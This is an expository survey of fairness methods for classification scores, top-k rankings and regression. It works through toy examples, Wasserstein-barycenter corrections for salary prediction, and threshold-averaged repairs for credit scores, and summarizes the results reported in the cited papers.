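# Fairness in classification scores, rankings and regression: which methods carry over

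## Three uses of a model's number and what fairness means in each

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat people differently by race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and of how to change the predictions when they do. Much of it concerns group fairness, which compares statistics between groups, such as the share of each group that a lender accepts or how often a model errs on each group's members. Most of the research has dealt with yes-or-no decisions, but many models output a number that people use in different ways. A bank that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan can refuse everyone below a cut-off, offer a better product to the fifty strongest applicants, or set each borrower's interest rate from the estimate.

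A *classification score* is a number between 0 and 1 that a model gives a case. A higher score means the model predicts that the yes label, such as repayment, is more likely. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision by giving a yes to every case at or above it. Sorting the cases by score gives a ranking, and a *top-k ranking* keeps only the k highest-ranked cases. *Regression* predicts a quantity, such as a salary, and uses the number itself as the output. The bank that sets interest rates from its score is also using the score as a quantity.

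The people who build a score often have no control over how others use it. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, give the example of COMPAS, a risk score in American criminal justice that one organisation developed to support the decisions of others. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, say one reason scores are so common is that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy. A fairness guarantee that covers one use therefore protects people only while the score is used that way.

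### Ten scores

Take ten applicants, five in each of two groups.

- Group A: 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10
- Group B: 0.92, 0.55, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05

A threshold of 0.5 accepts three applicants from A and two from B. If there are only three places, they go to the applicants with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, two from A and one from B. If the scores are read as quantities, such as the share of a loan each person will pay back, they average 0.55 in A and 0.424 in B.

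Squaring every score turns 0.95 into 0.9025 and 0.60 into 0.36. This lowers scores between 0 and 1 but keeps them in the same order.

| | Original scores (A, B) | Squared scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances at 0.5 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Places in the top three | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Mean | 0.55, 0.424 | 0.425, 0.275 |

Squaring the scores leaves only the shortlist unchanged, because a ranking depends only on their order. A decision depends on whether each score is above or below the threshold. After squaring, the applicants at 0.60 and 0.55 are no longer accepted, but squaring the threshold too, to 0.25, would restore their acceptances. A quantity depends on the values themselves and has no threshold to adjust, so the change remains until someone takes the square roots.

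Squaring made things less fair by some measures but not by others. The difference in acceptance rates stays at one fifth. The ratio of B's rate to A's falls from two thirds to one half, further below the four-fifths threshold in an American employment guideline. The gap in means grows slightly, from 0.126 to 0.149.

Order-preserving changes like this one are routine. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces both a probability and an unbounded linear term, and an analyst can report either as the score. Becker and colleagues also point out that a company could manipulate the score by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups barely differ and shrinking the parts where they differ a lot. Some measures of the gap would then improve, although nobody in the disadvantaged group had moved up in the ranking.

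### Places that run out

A threshold of 0.05 admits all ten applicants, giving both groups an acceptance rate of 1, but a shortlist of three cannot admit everyone. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) treats this as the crucial difference between classification, which labels each item independently, and ranking, which positions items relative to each other. If another member of A applies with a score of 0.93, nobody else's result changes at a threshold of 0.5, but the applicant at 0.90 drops out of the top three.

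Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, accordingly call a high position "a constrained resource", and *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) takes the idea literally and treats positions as goods to divide among the items. Scarcity also makes equality lumpy. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, measure the balance of a shortlist by the share of each group's members that reach the top k. Here that is 2/5 of A and 1/5 of B. Handing B a second place means taking one from A, which just reverses the gap. With three places and two groups of five, exact equality is out of reach. (Nor are the places worth the same, since an item's exposure, the attention it gets from its position, falls further down the list.)

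### Four definitions

In the table below, $G$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the true outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no, or an amount), $D$ is the decision, $S$ is the score and $f$ is a predicted quantity. Each expression must be the same for every group, except in the calibration row.

| | Decision | Score | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(D=1 \mid G)$ | $P(S \ge t \mid G)$ at every $t$ | $P(f \ge z \mid G)$ at every $z$ |
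| Equal opportunity | $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ | $P(S \ge t \mid Y=1, G)$ at every $t$ | no direct form |
| Equalized odds | $P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G)$ for $y=0,1$ | $P(S \ge t \mid Y=y, G)$ at every $t$, for $y=0,1$ | $P(f \ge z \mid Y=y, G)$ at every $z$ and every true amount $y$ |
| Calibration within groups | no direct form; nearest is equal $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G)$ | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s$ | $E[Y \mid f=v, G=g] = v$ |

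**Demographic parity** requires the output to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means every group receives a yes at the same rate, which is not the case for the ten applicants at threshold 0.5. For a score or a quantity, it means that any single threshold applied to everyone accepts the same share of each group, as Agarwal and colleagues note. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warns that using different thresholds for different groups can destroy this property.

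Equal means are a weaker condition than equal distributions. They are enough for yes-or-no decisions, where the mean is the acceptance rate, but in regression two groups can share a mean and still differ in distribution (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, 2025). If everyone in one group scores 0.5 and a second group splits evenly between 0 and 1, the means are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of the second group and nobody from the first. Full parity is a demanding requirement for a salary model. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) consider it natural in classification but often too restrictive in regression, and require equality only at chosen points of the distribution.

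To compare whole distributions, researchers use the *quantile function*, which gives the score below which a stated share of a group falls. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) writes it as

$$Q(u) = \inf\{t : F(t) \ge u\},$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of the group that scores $t$ or less. In words, $Q(u)$ is the lowest score at which that share reaches $u$. With five people in a group, the share climbs by a fifth at each score. For group A, then, $Q(u)$ is 0.10 for $u$ up to 0.2, 0.20 up to 0.4, 0.60 up to 0.6, 0.90 up to 0.8, and 0.95 beyond. Group B's steps are 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.92. At the median ($u = 0.5$) the functions give 0.60 and 0.45. The widest gap is one step higher, 0.90 against 0.55, although the two top scorers are nearly level.

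Demographic parity for a score holds exactly when the groups' quantile functions are the same. These functions relate a person's rank within a group to their score. The applicant who scores 0.55 ranks second of five in B, and the person with the same rank in A scores 0.90. Squaring the scores squares every value of $Q$ but doesn't change anyone's rank within their group. Many corrections for regression also preserve these ranks while moving the scores towards a shared target, such as the Wasserstein barycenter, which is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions.

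**Equal opportunity and equalized odds** take account of the true outcome, which demographic parity does not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that demographic parity lets a decision maker accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect predictor when the true outcome is more common in one group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that cases whose true label is yes get a yes equally often in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that cases whose true label is no get a yes equally often in every group.

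Suppose the true label is yes for A's three highest scorers and for B's applicants at 0.92 and 0.45. The 0.5 threshold accepts all three of A's yes cases but only one of B's two. It accepts none of A's no cases and one of B's three, the applicant at 0.55, so both criteria fail. Squaring the scores changes nobody's data or rank, but the same threshold then accepts two of A's three yes cases, one of B's two, and none of the no cases in either group. The gap in true positive rates shrinks from 1/2 to 1/6 and the gap in false positive rates disappears, while the gap in acceptance rates stays the same.

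A score satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of group given the true label. Again, applying the same threshold to every group then gives decisions that satisfy equalized odds too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a looser version that compares only averages. The yes cases must have the same mean score in each group, and so must the no cases. The score here fails this test because the yes cases have means of 0.82 and 0.685.

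The independence condition does not require a yes-or-no label, and Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, states it for both continuous and discrete outputs. Applied to salaries, it requires that among people who truly earn 40,000, predictions have the same distribution in every group. Checking this is much harder than counting errors, because it involves estimating a whole distribution of predictions at each true salary. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, set out to work around this difficulty. Equal opportunity has no direct counterpart for salaries, because somebody would first have to decide which salaries count as a yes.

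**Calibration within groups** requires that, among members of a group with score $s$, a share $s$ have the yes label. If a hundred members of B have a score of 0.55, fifty-five should repay. For a predicted amount, the natural counterpart is that people in each group with a prediction of 40,000 earn 40,000 on average. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives a stricter general form for models that predict a full distribution. The outcomes of the group members who receive a given predicted distribution must follow that distribution.

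Squaring the scores breaks calibration, because people at 0.60 move to 0.36 but still repay six times in ten. It preserves a weaker property, that people with equal scores have equal chances of repaying, whatever their group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) calls this between-group calibration, and much of the literature calls it sufficiency. *Classification* proves that, given sufficiency, a single relabelling of the scores, the same for all groups, restores full calibration, which here means taking the square root.

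Applying a threshold damages calibration in a way that relabelling cannot fix. Suppose each of the ten original scores represents an equally large batch of people and is perfectly calibrated. Among those who pass a threshold of 0.5, about 82% of group A and 73.5% of group B have the yes label. A yes decision therefore implies a different chance of having that label in each group, even though each score implied the same chance in both. Calibration does not apply to a ranking, because a ranking doesn't keep the score values.

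The criteria can also conflict with each other. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated within groups and also have equal average scores across groups for yes cases and for no cases only if prediction is perfect or the yes label is equally common in both groups. According to *Classification*, demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when the true label is yes-or-no, as in lending, differs in frequency between groups and has any association with the score. That result no longer holds when the outcome can take more than two values, so the two criteria may be compatible in a model that predicts salaries.

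### Before, during and after training

*Pre-processing* changes the data before training, ideally into a representation that carries no information about group. Any model trained on such a representation also satisfies demographic parity, however its output is used. *In-processing* builds the fairness criterion into training. According to *Classification*, this approach may achieve the highest accuracy for a given level of fairness, but it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline, and its methods usually suit only one class of models. In a recent example, Xu adds a training penalty that grows with the information the output carries about group beyond what the true outcome explains.

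*Post-processing* changes a finished model's outputs without changing the model. The version of Hardt and colleagues needs data on true outcomes to design the rule, but only each person's score and group to apply it, so it works even on a model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The common objection is that it openly sets different thresholds for different groups. Rankings allow the same three stages. For scores produced by a formula rather than a trained model, *Fairness in Ranking* (Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang, 2023) sorts the methods by whether they alter the scores, the formula or the finished order.

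With the ten applicants, the simplest post-processing is to lower B's threshold to 0.45 and keep A's at 0.5. Each group now has three acceptances, and both of B's yes cases are accepted, so demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold. Equalized odds does not, because B's applicant at 0.55 is still a false positive and A has none. With one fixed threshold per group, the only way to close that gap without rejecting a yes case is to accept all ten applicants. A less drastic rule uses randomness. It keeps B's threshold at 0.45, accepts everyone in A with probability one third, and otherwise applies the 0.5 threshold to A. This raises A's false positive rate to match B's, but only by adding mistaken acceptances in A, and the groups' acceptance rates differ again.

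None of this affects the other two uses. With B's threshold at 0.45, the top three still include two members of A and one of B, and the means are still 0.55 and 0.424. Some other corrections for decisions do change the ranking as a side effect. *Reranking individuals* (2024) shows that several fair-classification methods reorder people within their own group, so sorting the corrected scores gives a different list.

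## Salary prediction: giving every group the same distribution

An employer who pays the salary a model predicts has no threshold to lower, so a correction has to change the predictions. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) found the most accurate way to do this under demographic parity when the employer knows each person's group.

### Equal pay for equal rank

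Without a fairness constraint, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error for a person with features $x$ in group $s$ is $f^*(x,s)$, the average salary of people in that group with those features. The distribution of these predictions usually differs between groups, which demographic parity forbids. Variation in pay that features and group can't explain adds the same amount to every predictor's mean squared error, so the most accurate fair predictor is the one with the smallest mean squared difference from $f^*$.

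Chzhen and colleagues proved that, if the values of $f^*$ have a density in each group, this predictor is

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'} p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big),$$

where $p_{s'}$ is the population share of group $s'$, $F_s(t)$ is the share of group $s$ with a prediction of $t$ or less, and $Q_{s'}$ is the quantile function of group $s'$. To apply it, the employer works out what share of the person's own group has a predicted salary no higher than theirs. The employer then looks up the salary at that quantile in every group and averages the results, weighting each by the group's share.

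Suppose group 1 makes up 40% of applicants, and its predicted salaries (in thousands) follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. Group 2 makes up the other 60%, with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. A member of group 1 with a predicted salary of 55 is one standard deviation above the mean, ahead of about 84% of the group. The same position in group 2 corresponds to 70. The fair predicted salary for someone at this position in either group is therefore 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 70 = 64.

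Both groups end up with the same normal distribution, with mean 56 and standard deviation 8. Nobody moves ahead of anyone else in their own group, because $F_s$ and the quantile functions never decrease. The order can change between members of different groups. A member of group 2 with a prediction of 58, slightly below their group's average, drops to 54.4, while the member of group 1 with a prediction of 55 rises to 64.

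The total payroll stays the same, because of every 100 people at that rank, the 40 in group 1 gain 9 each and the 60 in group 2 lose 6 each. Chzhen and colleagues also work out what the employer pays for a pair with one person from each group, which rises from 125 (55 plus 70) to 128. The pair costs more because it counts both groups equally, although group 2 is larger.

### Why the answer is a barycenter

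The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared movement that turns one into the other. For numbers on a line, the cheapest way is to match equal quantiles, which gives

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1 \big(Q_\mu(u)-Q_\nu(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

A predictor that satisfies parity has the same distribution of predictions, $\nu$, in every group. Moving group $s$ from its original distribution $\mu_s$ to $\nu$ adds at least $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$ to that group's squared error. The total added error is therefore at least the weighted sum of these squared distances. The Wasserstein barycenter is by definition the distribution that minimizes this sum.

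Finding the barycenter only requires taking a weighted average of the groups' salaries at each quantile. At the 84% quantile, the groups have salaries of 55 and 70, and the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them is their weighted average, 64. Repeating this at every quantile gives the formula above.

*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently proved the same result and showed that the added mean squared error equals the weighted average of the groups' squared distances to the barycenter. For two normal distributions, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Group 1 moves from (50, 5) to (56, 8), which gives 36 + 9 = 45. Group 2 moves from (60, 10) to (56, 8), which gives 16 + 4 = 20. The weighted average, and so the added error, is 30. The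 theorem also covers weaker requirements on the groups' distributions. Requiring only equal means would add 24, since it would be enough to raise every prediction in group 1 by 6 and lower every prediction in group 2 by 4. The other 6 comes from equalizing the spread.

All of this depends on the density assumption, which means that no noticeable part of a group can share the same prediction. If a tenth of group 1 had a prediction of exactly 50, the formula would give them all the same salary, which hardly anyone in group 2 would have. Salary models with many features rarely produce such clumps, but classification scores often do.

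### The algorithm

In practice the employer has to estimate everything in the formula. Training the ordinary model takes data on actual salaries. The correction itself needs only unlabelled data, meaning people whose features and group the employer knows but whose salaries it doesn't. The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues works on top of any model:

1. Split each group's unlabelled people into two halves and predict a salary for everyone.
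2. Add jitter to each prediction (a small random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$) and sort each half.
3. For a new person, add jitter to the prediction and find its position in the second half of their own group.
4. Read off the salary at the same relative position in the first half of every group, and average these with the observed group shares as weights.

If each half of group 1 contains 200 people and each half of group 2 contains 300, a newcomer at position 168 in group 1 receives the weighted average of the 168th salary in group 1's other half and the 252nd in group 2's other half. The salaries need sorting only once, and each new prediction takes only a quick search.

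The suggested $\sigma$ is about 0.00001, far too small to affect anyone's pay. Its purpose is to break ties. Once no two predictions are equal, a new person is equally likely to land at any position among the people of their own group. The fairness guarantee follows from this, so it holds for every population and every model, however bad the model is.

The guarantee limits the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the shares of two groups that fall below the cut-off. If the smaller group has $N$ unlabelled people, the expected gap is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$. That is 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000, a loose limit for an employer with a small minority group. Chzhen and colleagues also give a much tighter limit of $2/(N+2)$, which falls to zero when the groups' samples are the same size. But this limit applies only after averaging each group's shares over every dataset the employer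 might have drawn, and an employer who fits the correction once uses only one dataset.

The accuracy guarantee needs more assumptions. The estimated salaries approach the ideal ones as the model improves and the samples grow, provided the density in each group stays between two positive bounds. Chzhen and colleagues concede that the lower bound is "rather strong" and expect a weaker condition to suffice. The normal distributions in the example violate it because their density approaches zero in the tails. The upper bound rules out heavy concentrations of values, and they think it is probably necessary.

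The procedure also uses the person's group at prediction time, which an employer may not be allowed to do. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) addresses that case by replacing the quantile formula with a smooth convex optimization problem. Its exact solution is the best fair predictor that doesn't use the group label.

### How much accuracy it cost

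Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, none of them about salaries. One has crime rates in 1,994 American communities. The others have the grades of 20,649 law students, of people in an American youth survey, of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students and of 5,000 students at an unnamed university. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the rest and repeated this 30 times. These are the averages for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees:

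| Data | Squared error, before → after | Largest gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 → 0.033 | 0.45 → 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.046 → 0.064 | 0.11 → 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055 → 0.070 | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Secondary school | 3.59 → 4.18 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| University | 1.31 → 1.49 | 0.10 → 0.01 |

A gap of 0.45 means that, at some cut-off, the shares of the two groups below it differ by 45 percentage points. The correction removed more than four fifths of the gap in every case, but raised squared error by between 14% and 65%. On the same forests, the earlier method of Agarwal and colleagues left gaps about twice as large, with somewhat lower error. The difference was larger for a linear model on the youth survey, where the most accurate competing method had an error of 0.156 and a gap of 0.50, while the barycenter method had an error of 0.203 and a gap of 0.09.

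Chzhen and colleagues emphasize that the relative gain in fairness exceeds the relative loss in accuracy. That comparison isn't very informative, because there is no natural way to weigh a percentage change in one against a percentage change in the other. On the law school data, error rose by 39% to close a gap that was initially only 0.11.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) shows that building fairness into training often can't do much better than correcting an ordinary model afterward. The result concerns the minimax error, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a class of populations. For methods that become fair as their samples grow, this error is at least the minimax error of ordinary regression, and at most a constant times the sum of that ordinary error and the error in estimating how to move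 each group to the barycenter. So when the ordinary prediction is the harder part to learn, as is common with images, text and other inputs with many dimensions, correcting an optimal ordinary model is as good as any fair method, up to a constant factor.

Like the earlier analysis, Fukuchi's assumes a density, but it replaces the upper and lower bounds with a milder condition and allows faster convergence than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the sample size $n$. It also requires that the correction stretch or shrink differences within a group by no more than a fixed factor. In the salary example, the correction multiplies these differences by 1.6 in group 1 and by 0.8 in group 2. The algorithm is harder to run than sorting, and Fukuchi acknowledges that its optimization step may be computationally difficult.

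### When the groups' outcomes really differ

The main objection to parity is that it may override real differences. If group 2 earns more because its members have more experience or work longer hours, giving both groups the same distribution makes the predictions wrong. Zhao (2021) proved in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* that, for any predictor that satisfies parity, the root mean squared errors on the two groups add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between the groups' true outcome distributions.

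The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Each group's error is at least the distance between the distribution of its true outcomes and the common distribution of predictions, so the two groups' errors add up to at least the distance between their outcome distributions. This holds even when the features would allow perfect prediction. Zhao proved the bound for predictors that don't use the group label, but the same argument works for those that do.

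If the salaries in the example were exactly as predicted, the distance between the groups would be $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\approx 11.2$. The barycenter correction would have errors of $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.7$ in group 1 and $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$ in group 2. These errors add up to the distance between the groups, which is the smallest sum any fair predictor could have.

Zhao also warns that a minority can lose accuracy while overall accuracy barely changes. If group 1 made up a tenth of the applicants instead of 40%, its added squared error would be about 101 and group 2's only 1.25, for an average of about 11. If the model predicted how large a loan each person can repay, the same error would leave many people in group 1 with debts they couldn't afford. The harm is harder to see in the salary example, where nearly everyone in group 1 gets a raise.

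One reply is that the target may be unfair. Chzhen and colleagues describe the predicted market salary as possibly discriminatory, and if it is, moving away from it isn't a mistake. This is a good answer for whatever part of the gap comes from discrimination. But we can't tell from salary records how large that part is, and the formula removes the whole gap whatever its cause.

### Closing part of the gap

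Another reply is to ask for less. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, from October 2026, lets the groups' distributions differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance. For two groups and squared error, the best adjustment keeps the weighted average at each quantile and changes only the gap around it. How the gap changes depends on which version of the distance the limit applies to:

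- A limit on the root mean square gap shrinks every gap by the same factor.
- A limit on the average gap subtracts a fixed amount from each one and closes those that are smaller than that amount.
- A limit on the largest gap cuts the big ones down to the limit and leaves the rest alone.

In the salary example, these rules give the following pairs of salaries (group 1, group 2):

| Rank in own group | Original | Exact parity | Halve the gaps | Subtract 5 | Cap at 10 |
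|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 45, 50 | 48, 48 | 46.5, 49 | 48, 48 | 45, 50 |
| 50% | 50, 60 | 56, 56 | 53, 58 | 53, 58 | 50, 60 |
| 84% | 55, 70 | 64, 64 | 59.5, 67 | 58, 68 | 58, 68 |

Halving the gaps moves everyone half as far as exact parity does. Squared error depends on the square of the movement, so it rises by 7.5 instead of 30. Closing the first half of the gap therefore adds much less error than closing the second. The results were similar in the paper's simulations, where a tolerance of half the original gap removed almost half of it and added about a quarter as much error as exact parity. When the simulated groups differed mainly among high earners, the cap left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

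The paper also predicted the logarithm of income for about 207,000 adults in California, using 2018 census survey data. Setting the tolerance to zero removed more than 90% of the gap between white and non-white adults in new data. The share of variation that the model explained fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 58.2%. This loss of accuracy was small because the two groups' distributions were already close, with a typical gap of roughly 20% in income. Keeping about half of the gap recovered about 61% of the lost accuracy.

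With three groups, the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, so an analyst who compared each minority only with the majority would have missed this gap.

Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at chosen points. They argue that if the disparity lies only in the upper tail or around a salary threshold used for a decision, forcing the rest of the distribution to match distorts predictions for no benefit. Both approaches limit how much parity can change the predictions, but neither separates a justified gap from an unjustified one, so a tolerance of 5 leaves a gap of 5 whether it reflects experience or prejudice.

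### Comparing people of equal ability

Separating the two requires some explanation of where the gap comes from. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) starts from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction as a member of another group. Its example is a student whose ability nobody observes directly. Ability and group both influence coursework, and coursework influences later grades. The paper proves that in this causal model, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among people of equal ability.

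The best predictor then uses the formula of Chzhen and colleagues separately at each ability level, so students who rank equally among those of their own group and ability get the same predicted grade. Because ability varies continuously, the algorithm sorts people into ability intervals and corrects predictions within each. Halving the bounds on unfairness and added error takes about eight times as many people, because both bounds shrink roughly with the cube root of the sample size. Generali Lince and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate.

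Ordinary parity can go wrong, as in a simulation where the observed signal rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other. Matching ranks across each whole group pairs high signals with high signals, so the most able members of one group get the same predictions as the least able members of the other. This left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. The correction within ability levels removed essentially all of it, but with an error about 18% higher.

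On records of more than 21,000 American law students, the results depended on how the researchers estimated ability. When they used an explicit causal model, ordinary parity and the correction within ability levels each raised error by roughly 5%, but ordinary parity left 8.8% of the counterfactual unfairness and the correction within ability levels left 0.9%. When they used a neural network, ordinary parity made counterfactual unfairness more than sixteen times worse. The correction within ability levels cut it to a fifth but left 77% of the overall gap between Black and white students.

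The causal model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group. Under that assumption, parity at each ability level implies parity overall, so a large remaining gap suggests that the network's estimates of ability differed between the groups. If the groups' abilities really do differ, critics of parity would want to keep the gap. If the estimates differ because the test scores are biased, the correction has preserved that bias. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever the ability estimate remains entangled with group.

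## Credit and risk scores: fairness at every threshold

A lender that runs short of capital or expects a recession may raise the score an applicant needs. Two groups with equal acceptance rates at the old threshold can have unequal rates at the new one. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and group B's from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts half of each group. At 0.7, it accepts 16.7% of A and 30% of B. At 0.3, it accepts a larger share of A than of B, 83.3% compared with 70%.

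### Averaging the gap over thresholds

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, average the absolute difference between the groups' acceptance rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This *threshold-averaged gap* is

$$\int_0^1 \big|P(S\ge t\mid G=A)-P(S\ge t\mid G=B)\big|\,dt.$$

In the example, the difference rises from 0 at a threshold of 0 to 0.2 at a threshold of 0.2, then falls back to 0 at 0.5, forming a triangle. The same triangle repeats between 0.5 and 1. Each triangle has an area of 0.05, so the threshold-averaged gap is 0.10.

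For acceptance rates, this gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions, which is the least average movement that turns one into the other. Moving one applicant from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the decision at a tenth of all thresholds, so distance moved and share of thresholds affected are the same thing. To see the equality in general, plot each group's acceptance rate against the threshold. The integral above adds up the area between the two curves in vertical strips, one for each threshold. Horizontal strips cover the same area, and each one compares the scores of people at the same rank in the two groups. The gap is therefore also

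$$\int_0^1 |Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)|\,du.$$

Here $Q_A(u)=0.2+0.6u$ and $Q_B(u)=u$. They differ by $|0.2-0.4u|$, which averages 0.10. When one group scores higher at every rank, the gap equals the difference in means, which was 0.126 for the ten applicants at the start. The equality with the Wasserstein-1 distance also holds for true positive rates if the comparison includes only people whose true label is yes.

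The gap averaged over all thresholds can be small even when the gap at one threshold is large. If 40% of group A score 0.52, 40% of group B score 0.48 and the groups are otherwise identical, the average gap is only 0.016. But a lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts that 40% of A and refuses that 40% of B. The average also counts thresholds that no lender would use. In the first example, the average gap is 0.10 over all thresholds but 0.16 for a lender that only uses thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

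### Repairing a finished score

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues correct a finished score $f$ by moving it part of the way to $f^*$, the barycenter score that the salary method produces:

$$f_\lambda=(1-\lambda)f+\lambda f^*.$$

If A and B are equally large, full repair ($\lambda=1$) spreads both groups' scores evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A score of 0.7 rises to 0.767 for a member of A and drops to 0.66 for a member of B. A threshold of 0.7 then accepts 25% of each group. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 moves each score half as far and halves the gap to 0.05.

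Full repair may overcorrect or undercorrect the gap in true positive rates, because it aligns the scores of whole groups and not just those of people whose true label is yes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the threshold-averaged gap is still a convex function of $\lambda$, so a simple search finds the best value. Each score changes linearly with $\lambda$ and people keep their order within their own group, so the difference between the groups at any given rank also changes linearly. The absolute value of that difference is therefore convex, and so is its average over ranks. Unlike the repair itself, the search needs data on true outcomes, and the smallest gap it finds may not be zero.

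The method was tested on predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, with results averaged over ten trials. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who earns more than $50,000 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

| Groups and criterion | Average gap | Largest gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, true positive rates | 0.219 → 0.025 | 0.430 → 0.068 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
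| Race, equalized odds | 0.142 → 0.021 | 0.299 → 0.055 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Sex, true positive rates | 0.065 → 0.014 | 0.114 → 0.042 | 0.884 → 0.882 |
| Sex, equalized odds | 0.035 → 0.032 | 0.077 → 0.079 | 0.884 → 0.882 |

The repair worked well where the original gap was large but barely improved equalized odds between the sexes. On the race data, the best $\lambda$ for true positive rates was about 0.73. An earlier method that enforces full parity did nearly as well on average, with a gap of 0.028, but its largest gap was 0.129.

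Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also describe the repaired scores as the best possible trade-off between parity and the average absolute change in scores. That is true only if the groups are the same size. If A makes up 80% of applicants, leaving A's scores alone and moving B's onto A's distribution achieves parity with the smallest average change, 0.02. Moving both groups to the barycenter changes scores by 0.032 on average. The barycenter is the best choice for minimizing the squared change, as in the salary problem.

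### Training for every threshold

Repair uses each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which the law may forbid. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (Chen and Wu, 2020) uses the group only during training, where it penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions. One version of the penalty compares smoothed histograms. The other assumes that the model's raw outputs, before conversion to scores between 0 and 1, follow normal distributions, and compares only their means and variances.

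The models predicted which Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The test measured how much the gap in positive predictions between the two groups varied as the threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.7. In an uncorrected logistic regression, the gap was 0.225 at the default threshold and varied by 0.145 over the range. Six models trained with the penalty for matching whole distributions had gaps of 0.035 to 0.075, which varied by 0.057 to 0.098. An older method that didn't try to match whole distributions did about as well, with a gap of 0.060 that varied by 0.079. All of these corrected models were right 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the uncorrected one.

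Matching distributions helped more with equalized odds. The older method's gap varied by 0.154 across thresholds, more than the uncorrected model's 0.123. The six penalized models' gaps varied by 0.040 to 0.109, at a similar accuracy of about 63%. A steady gap can still be large, however, and the model whose gap varied least had an average difference in error rates of 0.096 at the default threshold.

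*FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) applies this approach to credit and uses the Wasserstein-1 distance itself as the penalty. Sorting the scores gives the distance exactly, without histograms or normal distributions. The model adds a linear formula, which a lender can read and audit, to a neural network that captures only what the formula misses.

They tested it on eight public credit datasets, comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. Their reported results are for equalized odds, for which the penalty adds the distance between the groups' defaulters to the distance between their non-defaulters. The cost depended heavily on the data:

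- Among 30,000 clients in Taiwan, a penalty weight of 0.1 left AUC at 0.774, but a weight of 1 lowered it to 0.665. A weight of 2 cut the distance from about 0.08 to nearly zero.
- On vehicle loans, AUC fell from 0.641 to 0.611 at a weight of 0.1 and to 0.513 at a weight of 1, barely better than guessing.
- On the South German and British datasets, AUC stayed fairly stable at every weight.

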